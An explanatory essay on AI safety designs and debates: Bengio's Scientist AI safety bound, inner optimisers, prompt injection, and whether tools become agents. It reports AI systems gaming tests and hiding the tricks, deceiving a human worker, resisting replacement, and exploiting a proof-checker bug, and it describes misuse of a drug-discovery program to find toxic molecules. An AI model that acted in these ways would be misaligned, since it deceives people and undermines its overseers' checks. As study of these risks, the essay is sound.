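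That claim is weaker if the scaffold also calls an ordinary AI agent to come up with plans, which the design permits. People could read the code that calls the agent, but the agent's goals would still be hidden in its network. Safety would then depend on how well the guardrail evaluated the agent's plans.

### The safety bound

The guardrail gets its estimates of harm from the Predictor it is guarding. A Predictor that underestimated harm specifically where its outputs were dangerous would therefore pass the guardrail's check. The main theorem by Bengio and colleagues puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces such a Predictor.

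The theorem needs a definition of "dangerous". The designers first choose the harm H and an acceptable level of added risk, A_safe. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with a system that withheld every answer. The exact posterior, and not the Predictor itself, is the judge of that increase. At every step of training,

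probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell describes Predictors before training, when a network's settings are still random. Each Predictor that this random start could produce falls into a narrow band of loss, which measures how far its answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band.

Training moves Predictors towards lower loss, and it may also favour some Predictors over others with the same loss. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction of any band, at any step. After training, the dangerous fraction of each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the average over all bands.

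Suppose that at most one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band, so R_shell is 10⁻¹², and that training makes dangerous ones up to a thousand times as common. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a billion. If a company trained a thousand Predictors, the chance that any of them was dangerous would be at most one in a million.

If R_shell stays the same but something in the training favours dangerous Predictors so strongly that they make up half of a low-loss band, C_bad must be at least 5 × 10¹¹, and the bound comes to at least 0.5. The inequality is still true, but it is useless as a safety guarantee. A developer would have trouble telling which case applied, because neither quantity can be computed directly in practice, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

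Enrichment on this scale is plausible. A random network almost never translates French, yet training reliably finds networks that do. Sorting by loss removes much of this worry, because the theorem compares only Predictors in the same loss band, and a network that gets better at its task moves to a lower band. The remaining question is whether training would favor a dangerous Predictor over an equally accurate harmless one. Bengio and colleagues see no reason why it should, because the training signal doesn't measure harm. Such a bias could arise only if dangerous Predictors happened to share some other property that affects training, such as the steepness of the loss around them.

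### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many mistakes that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where the harm is severe damage to many initially healthy users. To allow it, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 dangerous replies for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be

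0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

The numbers are meant as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that mistakes are independent. But the figure is tiny only because the calculation treats them as independent. A single flaw, such as a tendency to rate warm and flattering replies as harmless, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one Predictor in 100 had that flaw, R_shell would be at least 0.01, and a 50-fold enrichment would raise the bound to one half.

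An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. Suppose a Predictor can make errors on a million possible queries, of which 10,000 matter for some harm. Its errors form a vector with one dimension per query. If that vector is equally likely to point in any direction, the 10,000 queries will account for about 1% of the total squared error. Suppose a Predictor is dangerous only if those queries account for at least 2%. By the appendix's formula, the fraction of Predictors that reach 2% is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰, because averages over so many dimensions are very rarely that far from their expected value.

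Real networks reuse the same internal features for many queries, so they tend to make related mistakes together instead of spreading their errors evenly. Bengio and colleagues recognise that their estimate can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss barely changes, since many Predictors in a band may then share them. The calculation explains how dangerous Predictors could be astronomically rare, but to apply it to an actual network, somebody would have to measure how that network's errors are related.

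### What the proof takes for granted

The largest unproved premises are that R_shell and C_bad are low, though experiments could count against them. For R_shell, researchers could train the Predictor many times from different random starts, group the results by loss, and search each group for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would prove little because the search might have missed them. For C_bad, researchers could choose a proxy for the dangerous group and test whether anything the training process responds to predicts which Predictors belong to it.

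The proof also doesn't establish whether the exact posterior would be safe behind its own guardrail. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, and small risks can add up. If each answer multiplied the odds of harm by 1.05 and the effects compounded, a hundred answers would multiply them by about 130, even though every answer had passed. A working system would need a limit on the total risk across answers, and Bengio and colleagues leave its design to later work.

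The argument makes several earlier assumptions about accuracy. The Predictor must approach the posterior on the questions people actually ask, and it must use words with their usual meanings. Its training must include enough of the harm questions that the guardrail will send it, or it could reach a low average loss while getting those questions wrong. The data and the prior must also be neutral, meaning that nobody has selected them to steer the system towards some outcome.

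A weaker result holds even if C_bad is not small, because it uses neither C_bad nor R_shell. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor eventually will be too. But real training stops well short of that limit, and the main theorem was meant to cover the imperfect Predictors that real training produces.

### An optimiser inside the network

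During training, a network might develop an internal process that pursues a goal of its own that nobody rewarded. Safety researchers call this process an inner optimiser. It could answer almost every question accurately and underestimate harm only when doing so served its goal.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem applies whether the errors come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary inaccuracy. In either case, serious harm requires a coordinated pattern of errors, and Predictors with such a pattern are rare in every band. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

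This reply is weaker than it looks. A fixed rule in the network, such as "rate this kind of action as safe", needs no memory, because the network applies it afresh to each query. A single inner optimiser could also produce thousands of matching errors, and multiplying the probabilities of errors as if they were independent is most misleading in that case. Bengio and colleagues can answer the usual account of how inner optimisers arise, since their training never rewards success in the world, but they have not measured how often one would arise anyway.

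### Predictions that bring about what they predict

A system can steer events even if all its forecasts are accurate. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The system publishes its probability of an upward move, and any figure between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability once people have seen it. The system could push the number towards 10, while making only correct forecasts, by publishing 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

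The formal version of consequence-invariance is meant to exclude this kind of steering. In the example, up and down are mirror images, and nothing in the past favours either. A predictor with no preference about the outcome should therefore give an upward move from +5 the same probability as a downward move from −5. Steering towards 10 breaks this symmetry because it requires an upward push from both places. The rule doesn't exclude steering towards zero, which preserves the symmetry because zero is its own mirror image.

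The protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether ordinary language can express them, which Bengio and colleagues have not analysed. They require the symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained Predictor will make lopsided mistakes. They say this requirement is hard to check from a system's answers.

Some forecasts have more than one right answer. Suppose depositors will trust a published forecast about their bank. If the forecast gives the bank a 2% chance of failing, few people withdraw their money and the chance really is 2%. If it says 90%, they rush to the counter and the chance really is 90%. Both satisfy the consistency condition

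q = Q(y | x, do(published answer = q))

where y is the failure, x is what the system already knows, and "do" means that the Predictor calculates what would follow if the system published q.

The 2025 paper avoided the problem by making forecasts for an imagined world where Scientist AI did not exist or had no influence. Such a forecast is by design not self-fulfilling, but it may be wrong about the real world, where depositors read it. In the newer design, the Predictor works out the effect of each possible answer, and the scaffold chooses among the consistent ones by a written rule, such as taking the one with the lowest predicted harm. If no answer is consistent, the scaffold can pick the one that comes closest. Someone still chooses what happens to the bank, but does so in code that an auditor can inspect.

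*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* suggests that the guardrail keep a range of harm estimates, instead of a single one, when there are several consistent answers.

If the estimates ranged from 1% to 20%, the guardrail in that 2026 paper would use the 20%. It could release the answer, withhold it or refer the decision to someone else.

### Beliefs the system cannot put into words

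A network may contain information that never appears in its answers. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". If the Predictor's internal calculations contained information about a danger that was missing from its stated probabilities, people could not rely on an answer just because it looked honest.

The Explainer is a partial remedy. It has to state the intermediate claims behind an answer, and the Predictor gives each a probability that affects the result. Training penalises claims that contradict one another or fail to support the conclusion, so a plausible story made up afterwards should make the system less accurate. A person would still need to be able to follow the explanation.

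Bengio and colleagues say that this does not fully solve the problem, since some internal representations may have no equivalent in language. They argue that their safety case does not need a full solution, because a hidden belief does harm only if it changes the system's answers, and to cause serious harm it would have to change many of them in a coordinated way. The argument therefore depends again on R_shell and C_bad, and the same bound is needed to answer both this objection and the one about inner optimisers.

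### What the safety case leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the formal argument, says the argument rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee". The argument covers one danger, a Predictor that develops hidden goals. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or the possibility that the designers specified the wrong harm.

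The Predictor's indifference to consequences doesn't protect people from misuse either. The guardrail might block the question about the toxin, but someone with a copy of the Predictor could run it without the guardrail.

Prompt injection is another exclusion, although the design may offer some protection. If a web page contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", the relabelling step records that somebody wrote them, and the Predictor isn't trained to follow instructions. LawZero expects familiar attacks of this kind to be much less effective. Bengio and colleagues leave the testing to future work and note that an attacker might target the relabelling step itself.

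That step is still unfinished. The formal argument lists what the step must achieve and gives examples, but it contains no complete method for sorting the world's text into observations and communication acts. The sorting is important because a false claim recorded as an observation would become part of the evidence that the Predictor has to explain.

The theorem also does not cover agents built on top of the Predictor. The design allows a scaffold to search the web or run programs to improve an answer, provided that new documents are relabelled and the Predictor gets no reward for the results. Training the Predictor on its own interactions with the world would bring back the pressure that the design was supposed to remove. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique on LessWrong, raises the related worry that the system, if asked how to cure cancer, might list steps that include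 building an agent. The guardrail could withhold that answer if it predicted the harm, but the theorem would not cover the agent if somebody built it.

Bengio is more optimistic about agents than the published theorem justifies. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, he described new research on turning the Predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Lu and Bengio still treat Scientist AI as one safeguard alongside restricted permissions, independent checks and monitoring that the agent cannot access.

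### LawZero's results so far

LawZero has not yet demonstrated a working Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini. In late November, LawZero's list of research included the 2025 proposal and a non-technical overview of the design, but no trained Predictor.

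The list did include one experiment from 2026, on ordinary language models. While a model was processing one sentence of a text, the researchers interfered with its activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. They either blanked out some of these numbers (a technique called dropout) or added random noise, then asked the model which sentence had been disturbed. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters each, could all identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing examples, the models could also learn to tell dropout from noise.

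Developers sometimes use dropout during training but not afterwards, so a model that can detect dropout might be able to tell when it is being trained. That would be a problem for anyone who relies on the model behaving the same way during and after training. The experiment gives more reason to worry about ordinary models, but it did not test relabelling, consequence-invariant training or the size of either term in the bound.

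LawZero has the means to try. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists and has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale.

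Wiblin cites critics who doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory. They also fear that it will arrive too late, because the leading companies' models are improving fast and are expensive to match. The design makes catching up harder, since the Predictor is not supposed to start from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper first experiment, which is to retrain an existing model on relabelled data with the new objective and see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

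## The view that tools do not stay tools

Bengio wants a new kind of AI because he expects ordinary models to pick up goals in training, even if people use them only as tools. Others have different reasons to doubt that tools will stay tools. Some expect owners to turn them into agents, because agents are worth more money. Some think that a sufficiently ambitious plan is dangerous whoever wrote it, and that the best plan a tool could offer would often be to let the tool act. These arguments are independent, so anyone who trusts tools has to answer all of them.

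### Owners who want agents

The standard commercial argument comes from Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that people who use agents will outcompete those who use tools, because an agent does not wait for anyone's approval and, in Gwern's view, also learns better.

The waiting matters because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person takes up a fraction h of the time a process needs, then even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of no more than

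1 / h

In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions. As long as the overseer stays, engineers can never make trading more than twice as fast, however much they improve the program. Human review also slows the work by a larger factor as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI system takes ten hours to do a job and an engineer spends another hour reviewing the result. Skipping the review makes the work 10% faster. If the next system needs only six minutes, skipping the review makes the work eleven times as fast.

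Reviewers may eventually make the results worse as well. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the engine's suggestions. By about 2007, Gwern writes, teams increasingly won because the human on the other team made a mistake, sometimes just a wrong click.

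Ordinary businesses face the same pressure. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats keeping a human in the loop as unstable. As AI does more of the work, checking that work becomes the scarce resource, and deploying AI without checking becomes "privately rational", meaning it is in the interest of the company that does it.

Gwern argues that an agent can learn from fewer examples than a tool because it can choose its data, whereas a tool learns from whatever data people give it. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a chemical starts to decompose, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. It would need about a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only ten if it could pick each temperature itself, because it could always test the middle of the remaining range. On simple problems of this kind, the number of examples needed to reach an error of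 ε is proportional to 1/ε for a passive learner and to log(1/ε) for a learner that chooses.

Being able to choose its actions helps a program even more when it is learning a skill. A collection of random robot-arm movements would contain hardly any successful grips, so a program could learn little about gripping from it. A program that controls the arm can repeat the movements that came close to a grip and improve on them. AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting the moves in records of human games, and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

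Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so it can match any tool, and it does better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when not to act. It also doesn't show whether the best agent would be much better than the best tool or only slightly better.

Much of this argument relies on a broad meaning of "action", which for Gwern includes a network's choices about which part of an image to examine, how long to keep computing and which example to study next. None of these choices requires influencing anything outside the computer. A network that focuses on one corner of a photograph has no more reason to deceive its owner than one that studies the whole picture. AlphaGo's self-play took place inside a simulated game, and the finished program could still have been used only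 to suggest moves. So Gwern gives good reasons to let a system make choices while it is learning, but weaker reasons to let the finished system act without approval.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, accepts that a system could in theory answer questions at a superintelligent level without pursuing goals of its own. The report still expects the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents, because human feedback is slow and expensive and owners will want to use less of it. It adds that an agent corrected less often relies more on its internal objectives, which makes any fault in them more serious.

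All of this explains why owners would want to convert tools, but the decision is still theirs. They can also get much of the benefit without full autonomy by choosing something in between, such as the systems in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that return control when they meet something unexpected. If the engineer in the earlier example reviewed only the riskiest tenth of the jobs, the average review time would fall from an hour to six minutes. The work would go five and a half times as fast, which is half the maximum speedup. Speed also matters little in many jobs. If a bridge takes years to build, an engineer spending a week on the plans will hardly delay it.

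Gwern allows that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. That seems right. Supervised AI is possible, so owners can keep their tools as tools, but they may not do so, and one cautious owner can't decide for the rest. Measurements of how much autonomy people grant AI are a better guide to whether tools will stay tools than either Gwern's argument or the possibility of supervision.

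### Plans that are dangerous to carry out

An owner might resist the pressure and let the system only print plans. Yudkowsky argued in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky that this restriction removes less of the danger than it seems to, partly because of how a program would have to find the plans.

Karnofsky's pseudocode scores every possible action, which no program could do for a serious problem. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20. A tool that beat humanity at such problems would need to do original research and write its own programs. For a hard goal, it would find a good plan but never the single best one. Which plan it found would depend on both the goal and the kinds of plan its search methods could easily reach, so even a user who knew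 the exact goal would not know what sort of plan to expect.

Yudkowsky also asked what score a program should use to choose how it explains its plan. A commenter had imagined a patient asking how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. If the program is scored on how accurate the patient's beliefs are, it might announce that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the forecast true and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the program is scored on good outcomes, it may tell useful lies. If it is scored on the patient's happiness, it may persuade them to take drugs. Bengio and colleagues took up a version of this problem fourteen years later in their work on self-fulfilling forecasts.

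Rob Bensinger argues that the danger lies in the plans themselves, whatever the planner's motives. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, he imagines drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that anyone could write down. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve something far beyond present technology, such as a fast computer simulation of an entire human brain. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because there are many ways to reach an extreme goal and few of them happen to protect everything people care about.

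Developers don't draw plans at random, though. A language model trained on human writing tends to propose the kinds of plans people propose, and people mostly plan on the assumption that everyone should survive. How reassuring this is depends on how the model became superhuman. AlphaGo learned from human games, then surpassed human players by exploring positions that no human game had contained. If developers train a planner in a similar way, by rewarding whatever reaches the goal, its plans may gradually stop resembling human ones.

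In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a good tool might often recommend turning itself into an agent with its user's goal. He supposes that someone asks a tool for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources they control. Those resources include the tool itself, which is intelligent and may be more useful than anything else the person owns. Making it an agent would therefore be the best plan for almost any goal. This step might not be explicit in the plan, which could instead call for copying the tool's software into another program, or for getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

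In the simplest case, a tool might recommend its own conversion into an agent because that is sensible business advice. The cloud-bill adviser recommended switching off idle test servers. New servers will be idle next month, so it might reasonably suggest letting a program switch them off every night, and the obvious program is the adviser itself. A manager who agreed would have turned the adviser into an agent.

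A reader of Armstrong's post objected in the comments that a tool told to complete a limited task and then stop would not create an agent, because the agent wouldn't stop. The reply was that "stop" applies only to the program's current run. A tool can suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, even if the plan is to turn the tool into an agent. The owner could rule out all plans that use the tool, but would also have to rule out plans that use copies of it or other companies' agents. It was also conceded in the comments that the argument certainly works in a toy example, but that nobody had shown how far it extends to real systems.

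Even so, printing a plan is different from pursuing it. Karnofsky's tool gains nothing if the manager accepts its suggestion, so it has no reason to argue for it. Armstrong writes that a tool without a hint of agency would nevertheless be "motivated to make us make it into a agent", but this doesn't follow from the rest of his argument. A program that ranks a plan first has no motive to get it adopted unless its developers also scored its messages by their results, which is the practice Drexler warned against. Armstrong does say that deception would depend on how people had programmed the tool's preferences.

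This reply addresses the risk of a scheming tool, but not the risk that a person decides to follow a bad plan. It also works less well for long plans, because nobody can write them out in full. If a chess opponent has 30 possible moves at each of 40 turns, a complete plan would have to cover 30^40 sequences, or about 10^59. In practice, the player has to make a move, see how the opponent responds and ask the engine again. A company that followed a superhuman adviser through a year-long project would have to do the same. The adviser would still only answer questions, but the company would constantly consult it and do what it said, which is the indirect form of agency that Armstrong described.

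### Training that rewards persistence

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), MIRI's Nate Soares links having goals to the ability to complete long tasks. He defines wanting by behaviour and makes no claim about feelings. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A strong chess program wants checkmate in this sense, because it gets there whatever its opponent plays.

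Long tasks in the real world rarely go to plan. A supplier goes bankrupt, or an experiment gives an unexpected result. A system that changed its aim after each setback would never finish, so one that does finish must keep steering back towards the same target. Soares thinks this is nearly a tautology.

He adds, with less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers intended. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people came to want things like good meals, warm nights and their friends' admiration. Those wants served reproduction well until people invented birth control. A developer who found a similar mismatch in a very capable AI might want to switch it off, and the AI might treat that as another obstacle.

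The definition is so broad that *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, finds "wantlike" behaviour even in thermostats. A thermostat makes up for an open window but does nothing to stop a person from unplugging it, because it cannot detect or prevent that. Safety depends largely on which obstacles a system can recognise and overcome, and on whether its owner is one of them.

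When Soares wrote the post, models were poor at long tasks, and he gave this as the reason they seemed to want so little. They have become far better at such tasks since then. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that translated Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. If Soares was right, systems that can do such work should also be harder to deflect from their targets.

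*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* provides some indirect evidence for this. It introduces simple tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability, and compares the scores with results on SWE-bench, which measures how well AI systems fix problems in real software. One adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. But better models tend to be better at most things, so the scores could be correlated even if the skills are unrelated. A system could also be adaptable without having any goal beyond the one in its instructions.

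Cases where AI systems got around restrictions are more direct evidence. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers cannot make an AI docile just by wanting it to be, because they train it by rewarding whatever succeeds. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by writing code that returned the expected answers or by altering the tests, and users reported that the model hid some of these tricks in other files. GPT-4 once needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

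Groups of agents have since gone further. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had a web-retrieval task and were using the board to communicate with one another. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference where one agent found a bug in the program that checked proofs. The bug let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick.

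These incidents support part of what Soares predicted. The agents kept going when they met obstacles, and broke rules to get past them. But they appear to have been pursuing the results people had asked for, or at least were measuring, rather than a private aim. The conference may be an exception. Several agents there denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, although nobody had asked them to police the others. Their aim was good, but it seems to have come from their training rather than their instructions.

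### Goals that nobody chose

Developers adjust a network until its outputs score well, but they do not choose how it produces them, so an inner optimiser with a goal that nobody rewarded could arise. Fixed rules may be enough for a narrow task, but a network trained on a wide range of tasks may do better with a general search procedure, which considers possible answers and rates them by some internal standard. Training scores only the answers, so any standard that gives good answers during training can survive.

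A company might train an AI adviser on thousands of past cloud bills and reward advice that would have lowered the total. One network might learn to look for waste, and another to look for anything that lowers the total on the bill. If cutting waste was the only way to lower the bills in the training cases, both networks give the same advice and earn the same reward. Their advice differs only after training, when the second network recommends moving half the servers to another department's account.

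In a passage quoted in Gwern's essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that a tool versatile enough to replace a superintelligent agent might need such powerful internal search that it began to behave like an agent without anyone having planned it. In that case, he thought, developers would do better to build an agent on purpose, because they could more easily see what determined its output. Gwern considered the danger mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, proved good at playing the part of an agent.

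An inner optimiser is not necessarily the sort of agent people fear. The second adviser might search for a smaller total while answering a question and do nothing between questions. It would have a reason to manipulate its owner only if its standard covered later events, such as next month's total. Evolution is also an imperfect guide to what developers will get, because it could not intervene when people invented birth control. Developers can change the training data and try again, but only if a model's misbehaviour shows up in a test.

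Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), gives a more specific account of where unstated goals come from. Models first learn to imitate human writing. People write in pursuit of their own goals, so the patterns a model learns carry some of those goals with them. Developers then apply reinforcement learning in several ways:

- **Reasoning.** The model writes out private reasoning before it answers, and earns reward for correct answers to problems that developers can check.
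- **Agentic training.** The model uses software and deals with people, and earns reward for completing the tasks it receives.
- **Alignment training.** The model earns reward for behaviour that human raters approve of, or that other AI systems expect the raters to approve of.

Developers use the rewards only to adjust the network, but the finished model still behaves as though rewards were coming. In Bengio's view, approval is a vague goal, since nobody spells out what the raters want, and a model can win their approval by flattering or deceiving them. This may be why chatbots so often tell users what they want to hear.

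Bengio offers two explanations for signs that some models try to avoid being replaced. Staying in operation is an instrumental goal, because a model that is shut down can't finish its task, and models may also imitate human writing, which is full of people who want to survive. If imitation is the main cause, models should resist replacement mostly in dramatic situations that resemble the stories they learned from. If the instrumental goal is the main cause, they should also resist in routine situations, and more often as they become better at planning. Bengio expects that misbehaviour could become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train them. He presents all this as hypotheses, and incident reports alone are unlikely to settle which cause matters more.

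### Wanting that ends with the task

Soares's definition of wanting fits two different kinds of system. The first overcomes obstacles to whatever its current instructions ask for. If a user tells it to cut the cloud bill, it works hard at that, and if the user asks for a faster website the next day, it stops working on the bill. The second keeps the same target whatever anybody asks for. Only the second has a lasting reason to mislead its owner, and users can redirect the first with a new instruction. Commenters pressed Soares on this distinction, and most known incidents look more like the first kind.

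Developers may be able to limit what an AI wants. Genewein and colleagues discuss "myopic" AI, which cares only about immediate rewards or short periods and so might avoid instrumental goals to some degree. A later review of Soares's post suggests that an AI could want to finish a long task but want even more strongly to act with integrity, as many people do. Another method is to reward each step for looking sensible rather than for its eventual result. On a six-month project, a reviewer could grade an hour of work at a time, and the system would get no reward for the final outcome.

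Reviewers grading the steps would mark down good ones they didn't understand, so the system might do worse than one that learned from results. It would also learn to please reviewers, and Bengio blames that kind of training for flattery.

The length of the task also matters. Drexler's reassurance about instrumental goals applied to short, bounded tasks. An AI that has to rewrite half a million lines of code over two weeks has much to gain from preventing a shutdown, even if it has no goals beyond that project. Genewein and colleagues point out that theorists have designed agents that cooperate with a shutdown or are indifferent to it, but they say nobody has yet turned these designs into practical guarantees for the largest models.

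It is also hard to confirm that a system's wants are confined. A model with a lasting goal might follow every new instruction in testing because obedience served that goal, and it would then look the same as a model without one. Soares expects the mismatch to show only when the system works on problems harder than any in its training. People would be least able to correct it then, but that doesn't show that the mismatch is likely.

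### Systems that only answer questions

Suppose an owner has only asked a model questions and has not given it a scaffold. By the commercial argument, the owner will be tempted to add one, but that temptation doesn't affect the model. The owner could add a scaffold later without changing the model. Even if the model has not become an agent, the owner might still carry out a dangerous plan it wrote.

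Of these arguments, only the one from training explains how such a model could become an agent while it still only answered questions. A model kept away from other software doesn't need agentic training, but it is still trained to imitate people and rewarded for answers that raters like. Genewein and colleagues say that a language model that answers questions and interacts with a lasting world is already an agent, though one that acts only through text and has less control than most. Even if its only goal were to reduce its future prediction errors, it could benefit from leading users to ask easier questions. Bengio's Scientist AI is designed to avoid this kind of incentive.

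Gwern's essay describes a real system that became more of an agent while still only making suggestions, though it was nowhere near superhuman in general. YouTube's recommender shows people a list of videos to choose from. At first, it predicted which video a person would watch next. Engineers then retrained it with reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state".

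Gwern suspects that something similar is true of Google Maps, Karnofsky's main example of a tool. Google presumably tests different versions on its users and keeps the ones that increase usage, so the program as a whole may be choosing what to display based on how it affects drivers, even if each route calculation ignores that effect. Both programs can only put suggestions on a screen. Restricting a system to answers therefore keeps it from becoming an agent only if its developers also avoid rewarding it for what people do with those answers.

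## The view that an obedient tool is itself the danger

A superhuman system that only answered questions and had no goals could still make a catastrophe more likely, because people with terrible goals would find it as useful as anyone else. Keeping AI as a tool would then solve the problem of AI pursuing its own goals but leave the problem of people misusing it, which might arise sooner.

### A person's aim and a machine's skill

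The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that an AI system could threaten humanity's future if it combined advanced skill, the ability to plan towards goals, and an understanding of what it could gain from power over people. But a person can supply the last two by choosing the aim, working out the strategy, and deciding when to act and when to hide, so the system only needs the skill.

The computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, had no goals. People spent years picking the target and collecting intelligence, and the worm did what they had built it to do. The worry is that superhuman tools would make this kind of skill available to people who could never have hired the engineers.

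The person and the machine together have all of Carlsmith's properties, so there is still a dangerous agent, but its goals are in the person. That matters because nobody can reliably read the goals of a neural network, whereas police have long experience of watching suspects. A person can also direct only so many systems at once. But a system might be good enough at chemistry or hacking to be dangerous in the wrong hands long before it could plan a catastrophe by itself.

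The argument needs five premises:

1. Somebody wants to cause a catastrophe, or wants power badly enough to risk one.
2. That person mainly lacks skill, and not money, materials or helpers.
3. A system can supply the missing skill in the form of answers.
4. The person can get those answers despite refusals, guardrails and checks on users.
5. Nobody stops the plan between the answer and the harm.

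Such people do exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier tried and failed to make biological weapons, although it had money and trained scientists. Most of the dispute is about whether attackers are held back by a lack of skill, and whether anyone would stop them if they gained that skill.

A rough calculation shows why. Imagine an attack that needs the right knowledge, the right materials, competent laboratory work and a successful release, and an attacker with a 10% chance of managing each. The chance of managing all four is

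0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. A tool that supplied perfect knowledge and nothing else would raise this to one in 1,000. If it could also coach the attacker through the laboratory work, so that the chance there rose to 50%, the total would be one in 200. The numbers are invented, but they show that a tool that helps with several stages is much more dangerous than one that only knows a lot. Better odds might also tempt more people to try.

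### A drug-discovery program run in reverse

In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues give a clear example of how a tool can be turned to harm. Their company used a program to look for new medicines. It proposed molecules and scored them, normally deducting points for predicted toxicity. For a conference on arms control, the researchers reversed that part of the score so that predicted toxicity added points. In less than six hours, the program listed about 40,000 molecules that scored above their chosen threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, although the researchers had not given the program these as examples.

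The program had no agency and closely resembled Karnofsky's sketch of a tool. The researchers only had to change how it scored the options. Training it against deception or power-seeking would have made no difference, because it only ranked molecules for the people running it.

The experiment supports the premise that a tool can supply knowledge, but the researchers did not test the remaining stages and made none of the molecules. A predicted toxicity can be wrong, and anyone who wanted to use the list would still have had to work out how to make a substance, obtain the ingredients and survive the attempt. Anyone able to do that could already have chosen a known weapon, so they probably did not need a longer list.

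The case is still a standard example. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* retold it in September 2026 and reported that quite a few scientists think existing safeguards are enough. Attention has moved from specialised programs to general language models, which can explain a procedure, answer follow-up questions and suggest what went wrong. It has also moved from chemistry to biology, where a weapon might spread by itself.

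### Novices in a laboratory

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against drawing conclusions from such results. They argue that the easier a skill is to test with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble professional work, much of which relies on knowledge that nobody has written down.

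*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, but only 77 could also use AI; the other 76 could not. The AI group had the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

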